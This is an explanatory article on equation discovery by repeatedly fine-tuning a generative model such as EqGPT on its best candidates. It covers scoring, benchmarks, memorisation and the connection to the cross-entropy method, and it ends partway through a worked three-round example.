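# Searching for scientific equations by repeatedly fine-tuning a generative model on its own best candidates

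## What the loop is and what it searches for

Repeated fine-tuning on the best candidates is a method of searching for an equation that describes a set of measurements. It joins a generative model, which writes equations, to an evaluating program, which checks each equation against the data. The search repeats four steps:

1. The model generates a batch of candidates.
2. The program gives each candidate a score, which is higher the better the candidate fits the data and usually lower the longer it is.
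3. The search selects the few highest scorers, the elite set.
4. Fine-tuning, a short spell of further training, raises the probability that the model gives to the elite set.

One pass through these steps is a round. In the next round, the model generates candidates again with slightly different weights. Before the first round, the model has already learned from known equations or general text, so even its earliest candidates look like equations. *Generative discovery of partial differential equations by learning from math handbooks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the loop "generation–evaluation–optimization". Its system, EqGPT, learned from a handbook of differential equations. Other researchers have run the same loop on computer programs, mathematical constructions and molecules, changing little except the scoring program.

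### Structure and coefficients

Equation discovery is also called symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, a scientist chooses the form of the equation, say a straight line y = a + bx, and the computer finds the numbers a and b. In symbolic regression, the computer also has to find the operations and their order, as Desmond (2025) explains in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*.

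Desmond gives a small example. The data were 100,000 points on an unknown curve, without noise, and the search returned

y = a · b^(x²), with a = 0.3989 and b = 0.6065.

Those numbers are very nearly 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, which makes the formula the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. "A constant times another constant raised to the power x²" is the structure of this formula, and 0.3989 and 0.6065 are its coefficients. Five other programs worked on the same data. Four of them found only approximations, and the fifth found the bell curve in a clumsier form. (The winning program was Desmond's own, which tries every short formula in turn.)

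A standard optimiser can adjust coefficients gradually in whichever direction reduces the error, but it cannot adjust structure this way because there is nothing halfway between a plus sign and a multiplication sign. Most systems therefore leave the structure to the generative model and the coefficients to a numerical routine, and a candidate is usually a structure with blanks where the numbers go. The routine cannot fix a bad structure. *FoundPDE* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) refines the coefficients of every equation its model predicts, and notes that this step can neither add a missing term nor remove a spurious one.

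The same split applies to partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which a quantity changes in time and in space. Let u be the concentration of a pollutant at position x along a channel at time t. Then u_t is how fast the concentration changes with time at a fixed spot, u_x is its slope along the channel, and u_xx is how fast that slope itself changes along the channel, in other words the curvature. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems*, use the equation for contaminant transport as an example:

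u_t = −μ u_x + D u_xx

The first term on the right describes the pollutant moving downstream at speed μ, and the second describes it spreading out at a rate set by D. The structure is the choice of these terms, and the coefficients are μ and D. Given estimates of the derivatives at many points, each term becomes a column of numbers, and a single least-squares calculation yields both coefficients. Scoring a structure therefore takes little computation, so the main difficulty is finding the right structure to score.

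### Too many structures, and too many that fit

A vocabulary of n symbols gives n^k strings of length k, so each added symbol multiplies the count by n. Many of these strings are not formulas, and many others are the same formula written differently, but the number left is still large. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) lists every formula of up to ten symbols that can be made from a set of eight (a variable, a free constant and six operations). There are 5.2 million valid formulas, of which 134,234 are distinct. Desmond estimates that a full run at that length takes about 200 processor-hours, and that even with far more computing power the limit would rise by hardly more than one symbol. EqGPT has a vocabulary of 56 symbols, which allows about 3 × 10^17 strings of length ten. No program can try them all, so the search has to sample, and its success depends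 on which strings it samples.

A good fit does not show that a formula is the true law, either. A polynomial of degree N − 1 passes exactly through any N points (provided no two share the same x), whatever law produced them. Scores therefore penalise length, which helps but cannot supply information that the data lack. Desmond searched for a formula for the expansion rate of the universe using 32 measurements, with a score that counts the information needed to write down the formula plus the information needed to correct its errors. Thirty-eight formulas scored better than the Friedmann equation, the standard one in cosmology. Desmond does not conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong, because the top formula behaves almost identically over the range of the data and is shorter. A related test on galaxies is more worrying because, even on artificial data generated from a known formula,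 the method favoured formulas that behave differently from the true one at very low accelerations.

Even perfect data can leave a differential equation ambiguous. For example, differentiating u = e^(x−3t) with respect to t multiplies it by −3, and differentiating it with respect to x leaves it unchanged. It therefore satisfies both u_t = −3u, which describes decay in place, and u_t = −3u_x, which describes a shape travelling at speed 3. A score that measures only fit will rate the two equations equally, however many measurements of this solution it uses. For linear equations, Scholl, Bacho and colleagues prove in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (2022) that the data determine the equation if and only if the candidate terms, evaluated on the observed solution, are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of constant multiples of the others. The condition fails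 here because u and u_x are the same function. Measurements of a different solution, such as sin(x − 3t), would distinguish the two equations, because it satisfies only the second.

### Formulas as sequences, and what fine-tuning changes

Language models write text as a sequence of tokens, small units drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A formula is naturally a tree, with an operation at the top and its arguments on the branches below, so it needs flattening first. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, read the tree from the top and follow each left-hand branch to its end before turning right. Read this way, the bell curve becomes seven tokens:

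×, a, power, b, ×, x, x

The list needs no brackets because each operation takes a known number of arguments, which is enough to rebuild the tree. Xu and colleagues instead keep the terms in their ordinary written order and treat a whole derivative, such as u_xx, as one token.

An autoregressive model writes such a sequence one token at a time. At each place it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens already written, and draws one. The probability of a complete formula τ with T tokens is the product of these steps:

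p(τ) = p(τ₁) · p(τ₂ | τ₁) · … · p(τ_T | τ₁, …, τ_{T−1})

A generator that picked uniformly at random among Bartlett and colleagues' eight symbols would write the seven tokens of the bell curve about once in two million attempts (8⁷ = 2,097,152). A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would write them about once in 128 attempts (2⁷ = 128).

Fine-tuning moves the model along that range. It treats the elite set as new training text and adjusts the weights in small steps to increase the average of log p(τ) over the set. This is the same next-token training that produced the starting model, but with far fewer examples. The score is used only to pick the elite set, so there is no need to calculate how it would respond to a small change in a formula, and any program can do the evaluating.

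The probabilities at each place sum to one, so making the elite tokens more likely makes other tokens less likely. One set of weights produces all the probabilities, so fine-tuning also affects formulas outside the elite set. If most of the elite set contains u_xx, the model will write u_xx more often in new formulas. The loop can therefore combine parts that scored well separately into a correct equation that no earlier round contained, but it can also settle on parts that scored well for bad reasons.

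### Other ways to search

Several other methods are used for the same problem. Sparse regression fits a fixed list of possible terms all at once and discards those with negligible coefficients. It is fast but can't find a term that isn't on the list. Genetic programming keeps a population of formulas and makes new ones by mutation and recombination. Reinforcement learning, which Petersen and colleagues use, also retrains a generator during the search, but it does so with a policy gradient, which changes each formula's probability in proportion to the difference between its reward and a baseline. Direct prediction trains a network beforehand on many pairs of equations and solutions so that it can produce the equation for new data in one go, as FoundPDE does for 20 families of differential equations. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen language model to propose formulas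 from a prompt that includes some of the best earlier attempts.

### Measuring success

On a test problem the true equation is known, and the strictest measure is exact recovery. Petersen and colleagues count a success only when a computer algebra system confirms that the formula found is equivalent to the true one. This works for short formulas in a common notation, but less well when one method returns an equation and another returns twenty lines of code. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead ask a language model, GPT-4o, whether two structures match when constants are ignored, and call the share of matches symbolic accuracy. Two of the researchers judged 130 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 123. The agreement is decent, but an error rate of about 5 per cent is as large as many of the symbolic accuracy scores. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026)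 reports finding in the logs that the judge had altered constants in the true equation, so the evaluation needed a safeguard.

Normalised error measures fit and needs no knowledge of the true equation. Petersen and colleagues divide the root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the target values. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues use the squared version:

NMSE = Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is a measured value, ŷᵢ the equation's prediction and ȳ the mean of the measurements. Zero is a perfect fit, and a formula that always predicts the mean scores 1.

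A method that fits the data better can be worse at recovering the right equation. On one part of LLM-SRBench, LaSR predicted every test point to within 10 per cent on about half of the problems, but found the right structure on only 6 per cent. LLM-SR, using the same language model, met the 10 per cent standard on only 40 per cent of problems but found the right structure on 32 per cent.

When nobody knows the true equation, the usual compromise is to measure out-of-domain error, which is the prediction error on data from outside the range used in the search. For problems that unfold in time, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues withhold the last 500 of 5,000 time points. Every method they tested did worse there than inside the range, and methods with higher symbolic accuracy tended to predict better there. This makes out-of-domain error a useful warning sign, but the correlation is across methods,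 so a low error doesn't prove that any single equation is correct. For example, both equations in the e^(x−3t) case extrapolate that solution perfectly.

### The Nguyen formulas and LLM-SRBench

The Nguyen formulas are twelve short expressions in one or two variables, long used as a common test in symbolic regression. They range in difficulty from x³ + x² + x, which all six methods in Petersen and colleagues' comparison recovered in at least 96 per cent of runs, to x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y, which none of the five methods that could attempt it recovered in any of 100 runs. They suit a generator that starts untrained, but famous formulas are a poor test for a language model trained on much of the published literature, because it may remember them.

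On the standard set of physics problems, drawn from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, it is hard to tell whether a model is searching for an equation or recalling it. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues found that LLM-SR reached low errors on these problems in fewer than 20 iterations, a sudden drop that they attribute to recitation. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports exact recovery of 31 of 120 Feynman equations and also interprets this as a sign of recall, although a competent search could produce the same count. *LLM-ACES* uses a better test on sets of differential equations, where it replaces every meaningful variable name with a neutral label so that the model can use only the numbers.

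LLM-SRBench alters the equations themselves. Of its 239 problems, 111 are Feynman equations solved for a different variable. For example, the equation for the energy of an oscillator, E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x², is rearranged to give mass, m = 4E/((ω² + ω₀²)x²), or frequency, ω = √(4E/(mx²) − ω₀²). Rearranging 100 equations gave 471 versions. LLM-SRBench dropped 53 that had no explicit solution and 307 that were much more complex than the originals, and it excluded problems that a small language model could solve without seeing data. The rearranged equations were considerably harder than familiar ones of equal complexity, which is fair evidence that memorization had improved results on the familiar ones.

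The other 128 problems are synthetic and cover chemistry (36), biology (24), physics (43) and materials science (25). Each combines standard terms from its field with an invented one. For example, a reaction rate might include kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. GPT-4o proposed the terms and checked the results for novelty, and two subject experts reviewed the problems that remained.

To check for memorisation, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues also had language models answer from the problem description alone, without data. The best model found the right structure on 7 per cent of the rearranged problems, and the models scored zero on the synthetic ones in almost every case. This suggests that models can solve little of the benchmark by plain recitation, but memory may still help. For example, the rearranged mass formula still contains the group (ω² + ω₀²)x², which a model may well recognise.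 With data, the best symbolic accuracy in 2025 was 31.5 per cent on the rearranged problems and 28.1 per cent on the synthetic ones, the latter reached only in materials science. Those results came from small models that are now well out of date, each limited to 1,000 calls per problem, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

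## A complete run: finding a differential equation with EqGPT

Xu and colleagues designed EqGPT for measurements that may be few and noisy. Once its language model has learned from the handbook, they fit a smooth function to each new set of measurements and run five rounds of the loop. Each round takes 10 to 30 seconds on a desktop computer with a fast graphics card.

### The starting model

All of EqGPT's training text comes from one book, Debnath's *Nonlinear Partial Differential Equations for Scientists and Engineers*. Xu and colleagues copied 221 equations from it by hand, kept only their structures, and divided these into 56 distinct tokens. A few tokens are operators (+, × and /) or mark the start and end of an equation. The rest are whole terms, such as u_xx, u_xt and sin(u). A minus sign isn't needed because the coefficients come later and can be negative.

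Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow that appears in several of the tests below, is

u_t + u u_x − ν u_xx = 0

where ν sets the strength of diffusion. EqGPT writes its structure as seven tokens:

u_t, +, u, ×, u_x, +, u_xx

Such tokens keep equations short, but EqGPT can write only the terms in its vocabulary and their products and ratios.

Reordering the terms of an equation doesn't change it, but a language model treats each order as a different sentence. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote out each structure 32 times with its parts shuffled, which gave 7,072 sentences. They trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, to predict the next token in these sentences. Training lasted 100 epochs (passes through the data), with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ controlling the size of each weight update. The trained model reproduces patterns from the handbook,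 such as which terms tend to occur together, but it contains no information about the system under study.

### Smoothing the measurements

To score a candidate, EqGPT needs the derivatives of u, but differentiating noisy measurements directly makes the noise much worse. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues fit a second, smaller neural network to the data. It takes position and time as inputs, outputs u, and has five hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Training stops when the error on held-out measurements no longer falls, usually after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs.

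The fitted network is a smooth function, so a computer can differentiate it exactly at any point. In the standard tests, EqGPT evaluates the function and its derivatives at 10,000 points and scores every candidate with those values. The loop never uses the raw measurements again, so if the smoothing has flattened a sharp feature, every candidate is scored against the flattened version.

### One round

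EqGPT generates 400 candidates in a round. To keep them well formed, it makes terms and operators alternate and gives zero probability to any token that involves an irrelevant variable. For a problem in x and t, that removes every token containing y or z. At each position, the program also has a 20 per cent chance of ignoring the model's probabilities and picking at random from the valid tokens. Burgers' equation takes eight choices, counting the end marker. The chance that none of the eight is random is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, so most candidates of that length contain at least one random choice.

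Next come the coefficients. EqGPT moves the first term to the left-hand side and uses least squares to fit the other terms to it. For the structure u_xx + u_t + u u_x, it finds the a and b that come closest to satisfying

−u_xx = a u_t + b u u_x

Fixing one coefficient rules out the useless solution in which all the coefficients are zero. Any term can come first, whereas many other methods require the equation to begin with u_t.

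The score is

score = (1 − α₀ log₁₀ N) × R²

where N is the number of terms and α₀ sets the penalty for length. R² is 1 minus the normalised error of the fit, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1. The fit here is to the left-hand term, usually a derivative. EqGPT does not solve a candidate equation during the search to see whether it reproduces u.

The ten highest-scoring candidates become the elite set. Fine-tuning on those ten sentences runs for five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the original, and takes a few seconds. The adjusted model then generates 400 more candidates. EqGPT compares the best ten of these with the previous elite set and keeps the best ten of the twenty.

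In a run that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, the leading candidates in the first round contained some of the correct terms but not the correct combination. After fine-tuning, EqGPT used the high-scoring terms more often, and by the third round it had found the right equation.

After five rounds and about 2,000 candidates, EqGPT selects the highest-scoring equation. The equation's structure is now fixed, but a final step refines its coefficients by training the smoothing network again with an added penalty wherever the network's output violates the equation.

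### Scoring two equations by hand

The value of α₀ determines how much better a longer equation must fit to win. Xu and colleagues set it to 0.2 for their standard tests, 0.3 for a comparison with a method called GP-SINDy, and 1 for irregular regions and higher dimensions. A perfect fit then earns the following scores:

| Number of terms | α₀ = 0.2 | α₀ = 0.3 | α₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.910 | 0.699 |
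| 3 | 0.905 | 0.857 | 0.523 |
| 4 | 0.880 | 0.819 | 0.398 |
| 5 | 0.860 | 0.790 | 0.301 |

The equation for contaminant transport, u_t = −μ u_x + D u_xx, is simple enough to score by hand. Suppose that the flow speed μ is 1, that there is no noise, and that at one moment the concentration, measured from its average, is u = sin x + sin 2x. Its derivatives are

u_x = cos x + 2 cos 2x

u_xx = −sin x − 4 sin 2x

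Over a full cycle, the mean square of u_x is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and that of u_xx is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. The two are uncorrelated, so the mean square of u_t is 2.5 + 8.5D². The correct structure has three terms and fits perfectly, so with α₀ = 0.2 it scores 0.905. Its rival is u_t + u_x, which leaves out diffusion. That structure accounts only for the 2.5:

R² = 2.5 / (2.5 + 8.5D²)

If D is 0.2, the rival has an R² of 0.880 and a score of 0.940 × 0.880 = 0.827, which is lower than the correct structure's score. If D is 0.1, the rival's R² rises to 0.967 and its score to 0.909, so the wrong structure scores higher than the correct one even though the data are perfect.

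The changeover comes at a D of about 0.11, or about 0.31 with α₀ = 1, and the wrong structure would be selected in both cases. A heavy penalty therefore removes weak but real terms along with spurious ones. Xu and colleagues could check whether a setting gave the right answer because they tested on known equations, but someone searching for an unknown equation cannot.

### Tests on known equations

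The main test used eight equations. Six are standard, including Burgers' equation, the wave equation and the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation for waves in shallow water. The other two come from the handbook and contain the less common terms u_xt and u_x/x. For each test, Xu and colleagues removed the target from the 221 structures and retrained the model, so EqGPT could not repeat the target from its training text. The target's individual terms could still appear in other equations, as u_xt did. Leaving the target in made little difference to the results.

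Xu and colleagues then made the data worse until EqGPT failed, raising the noise in steps of 25 per cent and cutting the number of points from 10,000 to as few as 100. (At 50 per cent noise, the standard deviation of the errors is half that of u itself.) In most cases EqGPT tolerated more than 50 per cent noise and needed fewer than 1,000 points. It recovered the equation containing u_x/x from 100 points. They credit this robustness mainly to the smoothing network, so these results are better evidence for the smoothing than for the search.

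Other tests used Laplace's and Poisson's equations, which describe steady states such as a temperature that no longer changes, on awkward shapes: a disk, a smiling face, the letters "EITech" and a three-dimensional space shuttle. EqGPT found the correct equation structure every time. The coefficient error was 0.63 per cent on the shuttle and below 2 per cent on the letters.

In a two-dimensional version of Burgers' equation, EqGPT replaced u_xx + u_yy with the equivalent single token Δu. This shortened the equation from five terms to four and, with α₀ = 1, raised the highest possible score from 0.301 to 0.398. The penalty worked as intended here only because the vocabulary included a token for the sum.

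The hardest simulation was of water displacing oil in three dimensions. Xu and colleagues extended the vocabulary for it and raised the number of candidates to 600 a round. The true equation for water contains the term 0.085 ∇·(K∇P), where P is pressure and K measures how easily water passes through the rock. EqGPT found this term in expanded form, as two separate terms:

0.095 ∇K·∇P + 0.121 K ΔP

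Both coefficients should be 0.085, so the second is 42 per cent too large. Xu and colleagues consider the errors acceptable for such a complex system. But in the true equation the term describes water moving from place to place, with none created or lost, and this holds only if the two coefficients are equal. The fitted equation therefore does not conserve water, even though it is a complete success when scored by the number of correct terms.

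### Comparison with other methods

Xu and colleagues also ran eight other methods on the eight equations, using 10,000 points without noise. All the methods received the same smoothed data.

PDE-FIND, W-SINDy and WeakIdent use sparse regression to select terms from a fixed list. They were the fastest methods, but the list usually didn't include terms such as u_x/x. A longer list makes it harder to select the correct terms, and the resulting equations tend to contain redundant ones. PDE-READ and PINN-SR combine sparse regression with neural networks. PINN-SR was slow because it alternates between training its network and selecting terms. It also depended on a good starting point.

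GGA, a genetic algorithm, was quick on simple equations but failed on equations with terms that its mutation and recombination rules could not build. DISCOVER, which trains a generator by reinforcement learning, could build such terms but took nearly 20 minutes on the equation containing u_x/x. LLM4ED, which prompts a general language model, also took much longer than EqGPT. EqGPT took tens of seconds, a little longer than sparse regression or GGA took on the easier equations.

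This is good evidence that EqGPT is useful as a whole, but it does not show why. DISCOVER could generate up to 50,000 candidates (500 in each of 100 iterations), while EqGPT generated about 2,000. The two differ in both their update rule and their vocabulary, and EqGPT had the advantage of training on 220 related equations. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the handbook and to the way EqGPT represents equations.

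For noisy data, EqGPT was compared with a stronger baseline, GP-SINDy, which smooths measurements with a statistical method called a Gaussian process before applying sparse regression. The target was Burgers' equation with a diffusion coefficient of 0.5. With 2,665 or 1,353 points, GP-SINDy found the right structure at noise levels up to 20 per cent. With 697 points, it failed at every noise level tested, from 2 per cent up. EqGPT succeeded with 697 points and 30 per cent noise, and its coefficients were more accurate than GP-SINDy's at equal noise.

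GP-SINDy had to choose from 15 terms in this test. It does better with a shorter list that stops at second derivatives, but a researcher would need to know in advance that the equation contains no higher derivatives.

These figures are hard to apply to other work. Lou and colleagues, three of whom also worked on EqGPT, point out that there is no widely adopted benchmark for discovering partial differential equations. Researchers usually generate their own data, and differences in starting conditions or how they add noise can affect the results as much as the method does.

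### How much fine-tuning contributed

Wan, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows*, list twelve systems for equation discovery but describe only two as updating the model during the search: EqGPT and PiT-PO, which uses reinforcement learning. EqGPT's results don't settle whether fine-tuning during the search helps.

In some tests, fine-tuning cannot have helped to find the equation. On the disk, for example, the correct equation appeared in the first round, before any fine-tuning. The starting model and the 20 per cent of random choices were enough to find it, and the remaining four rounds could only confirm it.

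For the space shuttle, the scores of the ten best equations rose gradually from round to round. EqGPT keeps the ten best candidates found so far, so their scores can never fall, and they would usually rise with more attempts even if the model learned nothing.

Extra attempts alone can greatly raise the chance of success. If a model with fixed weights writes the correct structure once in 1,000 attempts, on average, its chance of finding it is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33 per cent, in one round of 400 attempts and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86 per cent, over five rounds. Most runs would therefore find the equation without fine-tuning, many of them in a later round.

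The run that reached the right answer in the third round suggests more strongly that fine-tuning helps, because Xu and colleagues report that EqGPT increasingly favoured the high-scoring terms. But this is one example, and they describe the effect of fine-tuning on the model as slight. Their ablation experiments, which remove part of a system to see what it contributes, vary the number and diversity of the handbook equations, and they found that more equations and more varied ones improved performance. They do not describe a run without fine-tuning.

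An experiment that takes little compute could test whether retraining helps EqGPT find the correct equation. It would draw 2,000 candidates from the unchanged starting model, with the same random choices and the same score, and count how often the correct equation appeared. Repeating the search many times on the harder equations, with and without retraining, would show what retraining adds. Until someone does this, EqGPT shows clearly how to run the loop but provides only weak evidence that retraining is what makes it work.

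### An equation for waves about to break

The most ambitious use of EqGPT was to search for an equation for steep water waves as they approach breaking. Physicists have good equations for ordinary water waves, but Xu and colleagues know of no theoretical equation that describes these steep waves in terms of surface height alone.

The data came from a 27-metre glass-walled tank at Imperial College London. A paddle at one end sent out groups of waves of different lengths, timed to meet and form a breaking wave. Three cameras filmed the water through the glass at 20 frames a second, and software traced the surface in each frame up to the moment breaking began. The tank's columns blocked part of the view, which left gaps between the three stretches of surface. Twelve experiments with different wave groups gave 4,583,721 data points.

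Xu and colleagues measured distance and height in wavelengths and time in wave periods, so that experiments with different waves would be comparable. They fitted a separate smoothing network to each experiment and gave every candidate the average of its twelve scores. A structure therefore had to suit all the experiments, although its coefficients could vary between them. The winner was

η_t = c₁ η_x + c₂ η_xxx + c₃ (η²)_xxx

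where η is the height of the surface.

In these units, a wave that keeps its shape and moves forward one wavelength per period satisfies η_t = −η_x, so c₁, the coefficient of the first term on the right, should be close to −1. The second term, which also appears in the KdV equation, makes waves of different lengths travel at different speeds.

The third term is the unusual one. For a single wave η = a sin kx, it works out as

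(η²)_xxx = −4a²k³ sin 2kx

This is a wave of half the original length. Its size is proportional to the square of the original wave's height, so doubling the height makes it four times as large. The term therefore has little influence on gentle waves, but in steep ones it transfers energy to shorter wavelengths. Xu and colleagues note that earlier studies also linked breaking to increased energy at high frequencies, which makes the term physically plausible.

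The term (η²)_xxx came from an unexpected part of the handbook, a chapter on compactons, which are solitary waves that fall to exactly zero outside a limited stretch. The chapter treats them mathematically and does not mention breaking waves. EqGPT's operators can add, multiply and divide terms but cannot differentiate a product, so (η²)_xxx must already have been in the vocabulary as a single token. The discovery was that this term, in this combination, fits wave data. Xu and colleagues reasonably point out that few people would have thought to put it on a list for sparse regression. But the search could only use terms in its vocabulary, so it could not have found an equally strange term that the handbook left out.

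To check the equation, Xu and colleagues first compared its two sides at the onset of breaking and found that they agreed well. This is close to what the score already measures, so good agreement was likely. They then stepped the equation forward in time, and the predicted surface also closely matched the observed one.

The second check is stronger than the first because the search never solves its candidates. Lou and colleagues argue that solvability should be a standard test, since an equation can fit the data well and still fail to produce a meaningful solution. The wave equation passed at least a limited version of that test.

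Both checks used the experiments that had guided the search. Xu and colleagues report no predictions for an experiment outside the original twelve, another tank or an independent simulation, and they do not compare the equation's forecasts with those of an existing wave model. The coefficients also change somewhat with the initial conditions, and there is no rule for calculating them in advance. To predict a new group of waves, one would first have to measure part of its motion and fit c₁, c₂ and c₃ to that measurement.

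Related work on waves that are already breaking went further. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Boundary Equations for Wave Breaking using Machine Learning*, applied DISCOVER to 225 simulations of breaking waves. Four of the ten researchers later worked on EqGPT. They began with ordinary waves, where the answer is known, and recovered the standard equation with coefficients of −1.043 and 0.978 in place of −1 and 1. For breaking waves they found

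η_t = −(g/ω_p) η_x − (ω_p/π) B η_x

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, ω_p is the main frequency of the wave group and B is the height of its envelope, the outline that encloses the individual crests. The coefficients here follow from gravity and the frequency, so the equation can make a prediction for a new wave without another fit.

Tang and colleagues tested the equation on waves simulated by a different program, where it came much closer to the true rate of change than the standard equation did. They also tested it in a tank experiment, using the measured surface outside the breaking region to constrain the calculation. It reproduced the start of breaking and the overall movement of the water, but not the splashes. This success does not count against EqGPT's equation, because the two equations describe different stages of a wave. The same kinds of test would suit EqGPT's equation,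 starting with wave groups not used in the search.

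## What training on the best candidates does to the model

EqGPT's tests don't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. A short calculation shows how training on an elite set changes a model's probabilities and when that change should make the correct equation easier to find.

### Deriving the update

Let p_old(x) be the probability that the model writes candidate x, and let γ be the score that a candidate needs to enter the elite set. In a very large batch, every candidate turns up about as often as its probability implies. The share of the elite set that consists of x is then

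q(x) = p_old(x) · 1[score(x) ≥ γ] / Z

The factor 1[score(x) ≥ γ] equals 1 for candidates that reach the threshold and 0 for all others. Z is the total probability of the candidates that reach it, and dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to one.

Fine-tuning increases the average of log p(x) over the elite set, where p is the model in training. In a large batch this average is Σ q(x) log p(x), which equals

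Σ q(x) log q(x) − Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Training has no effect on Σ q(x) log q(x), which does not contain p. The sum after the minus sign is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, so the average is highest when p equals q:

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · 1[score(x) ≥ γ]

Perfect training would therefore remove every candidate below the threshold from the old model's distribution and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. EqGPT selects 10 candidates out of 400 in its first round, so Z is about 0.025 and each candidate above the threshold becomes about 40 times as likely. Because this factor is the same for the whole elite set, its best member gains no advantage over its worst until a later round, when the threshold has risen above the worst one's score.

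Two practical details change the formula a little. EqGPT makes some of its choices at random, so p_old has to describe the whole sampling procedure, not just the network. If a program discards duplicates, an equation that the model generated fifty times counts the same as one it generated once, so the target gives every elite candidate equal probability, however likely each was before.

### The cross-entropy method and its relatives

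Statisticians know this procedure as the cross-entropy method. Reuven Rubinstein developed it in the 1990s to estimate the probabilities of rare events and then adapted it to optimisation. The name comes from the cross-entropy of q and p, −Σ q(x) log p(x), which is smallest when the likelihood of the elite set is greatest. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) and a well-known 2005 tutorial by de Boer and colleagues both define the method as drawing N samples, keeping a fixed fraction with the best scores, and choosing the parameters that make those samples most likely. According to *CEoptim* (2015), which describes a software package for the method, the fraction is typically between 1 and 10 per cent. EqGPT keeps 2.5 per cent.

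The classic version uses a much simpler distribution than a neural network. For a list of yes-or-no choices, it stores one probability per choice and updates each probability by counting. If seven of ten elite samples have a "yes" in some position, the new probability there is 0.7. A neural network's weights can't be set by counting, so the loop uses gradient steps to increase the same likelihood.

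Researchers in evolutionary computation arrived at the idea from another direction. Instead of mutating and recombining the survivors of each generation, an estimation-of-distribution algorithm fits a probability distribution to them and samples the next generation from it. Brookes, Busia and colleagues (2019), in *A view of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms through the lens of Expectation-Maximization*, write the general update as

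θ_new = the θ that maximises Σ W(score(xᵢ)) · log p(xᵢ | θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and W turns a score into a weight. The cross-entropy method is the case in which W is 1 for the elite set and 0 for everything else.

Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) used a neural network as the distribution in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*. The network wrote short programs in a language with eight commands, and they trained it on the best distinct programs found so far. They noted the resemblance to the cross-entropy method. Unlike EqGPT's network, theirs had no earlier training, so it learned everything it knew about good programs from the loop.

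In games and reasoning, the same idea is called expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced the term in 2017 for work on the board game Hex. A slow tree search found strong moves, a network learned to imitate them, and the trained network then improved the search. In mathematical reasoning, checking the final answer replaces the tree search. *Echo Chamber* (2025) gives a typical recipe for school-level problems: sample 64 solutions to each problem, keep the distinct ones that reach the correct answer, fine-tune on them, and repeat.

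That recipe differs from EqGPT's loop in two ways. Its threshold never rises, because a solution is either correct or not, and each round of training restarts from the original model, using solutions sampled from the latest model. *Echo Chamber* found that the model's outputs changed more slowly with this recipe than with reinforcement learning. It suggests that the restarts were the reason and may help preserve variety.

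### Partial updates

The derivation assumes that training continues until the model matches the elite set. EqGPT stops long before that, after five epochs at a low learning rate. A simple way to describe such a partial update is to give the old distribution a weight of 1 − δ and the elite set a weight of δ, and to maximise

(1 − δ) Σ p_old(x) log p(x) + δ Σ q(x) log p(x)

By the same argument as before, the maximum is the mixture

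p_new(x) = (1 − δ) p_old(x) + δ q(x)

With δ = 1, the update completely replaces the old distribution. With δ = 0.2, a candidate outside the elite set keeps 80 per cent of its probability.

The mixture is exact for a plain list of candidates with a probability for each, but only a guide for a neural network. Ollivier and colleagues obtain their partial updates from the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes. Ordinary training measures it by how much the weights change, and they note that the resulting difference can be as large as the step itself. For example, if the weights are the log-probabilities of the candidates, an ordinary gradient step changes each probability by an amount proportional to that probability, so a rare formula gains much less probability than the mixture would give it.

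### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the true law is Burgers' equation and the model can write only five structures. The correct structure scores 0.905, the maximum for three terms when α₀ is 0.2. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Structure | Score | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| u_t + u_x | 0.45 | 50% |
| u_t + u_xx | 0.52 | 30% |
| u_t + u_x + u_xx | 0.63 | 15.5% |
| u_t + u u_x | 0.80 | 4% |
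| u_t + u u_x + u_xx (correct) | 0.905 | 0.5% |

The elite set is the best tenth of each batch. We first assume that batches are so large that chance plays no part. In round 1, the correct structure and u_t + u u_x together fill 45% of the elite set (4.5% of the batch), and copies of u_t + u_x + u_xx fill the other 55%. Full replacement sets the model's probabilities to these elite-set shares, while a partial update with δ = 0.2 moves each probability a fifth of the way towards them.

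| Structure | Full: round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Partial: round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_t + u_x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 32% | 25.6% |
| u_t + u_xx | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24% | 19.2% | 15.4% |
| u_t + u_x + u_xx | 55% | 0 | 0 | 23.4% | 18.7% | 15.0% |
| u_t + u u_x | 40% | 50% | 0 | 11.2% | 26.2% | 33.1% |
| Correct | 5% | 50% | 100% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 11.0% |

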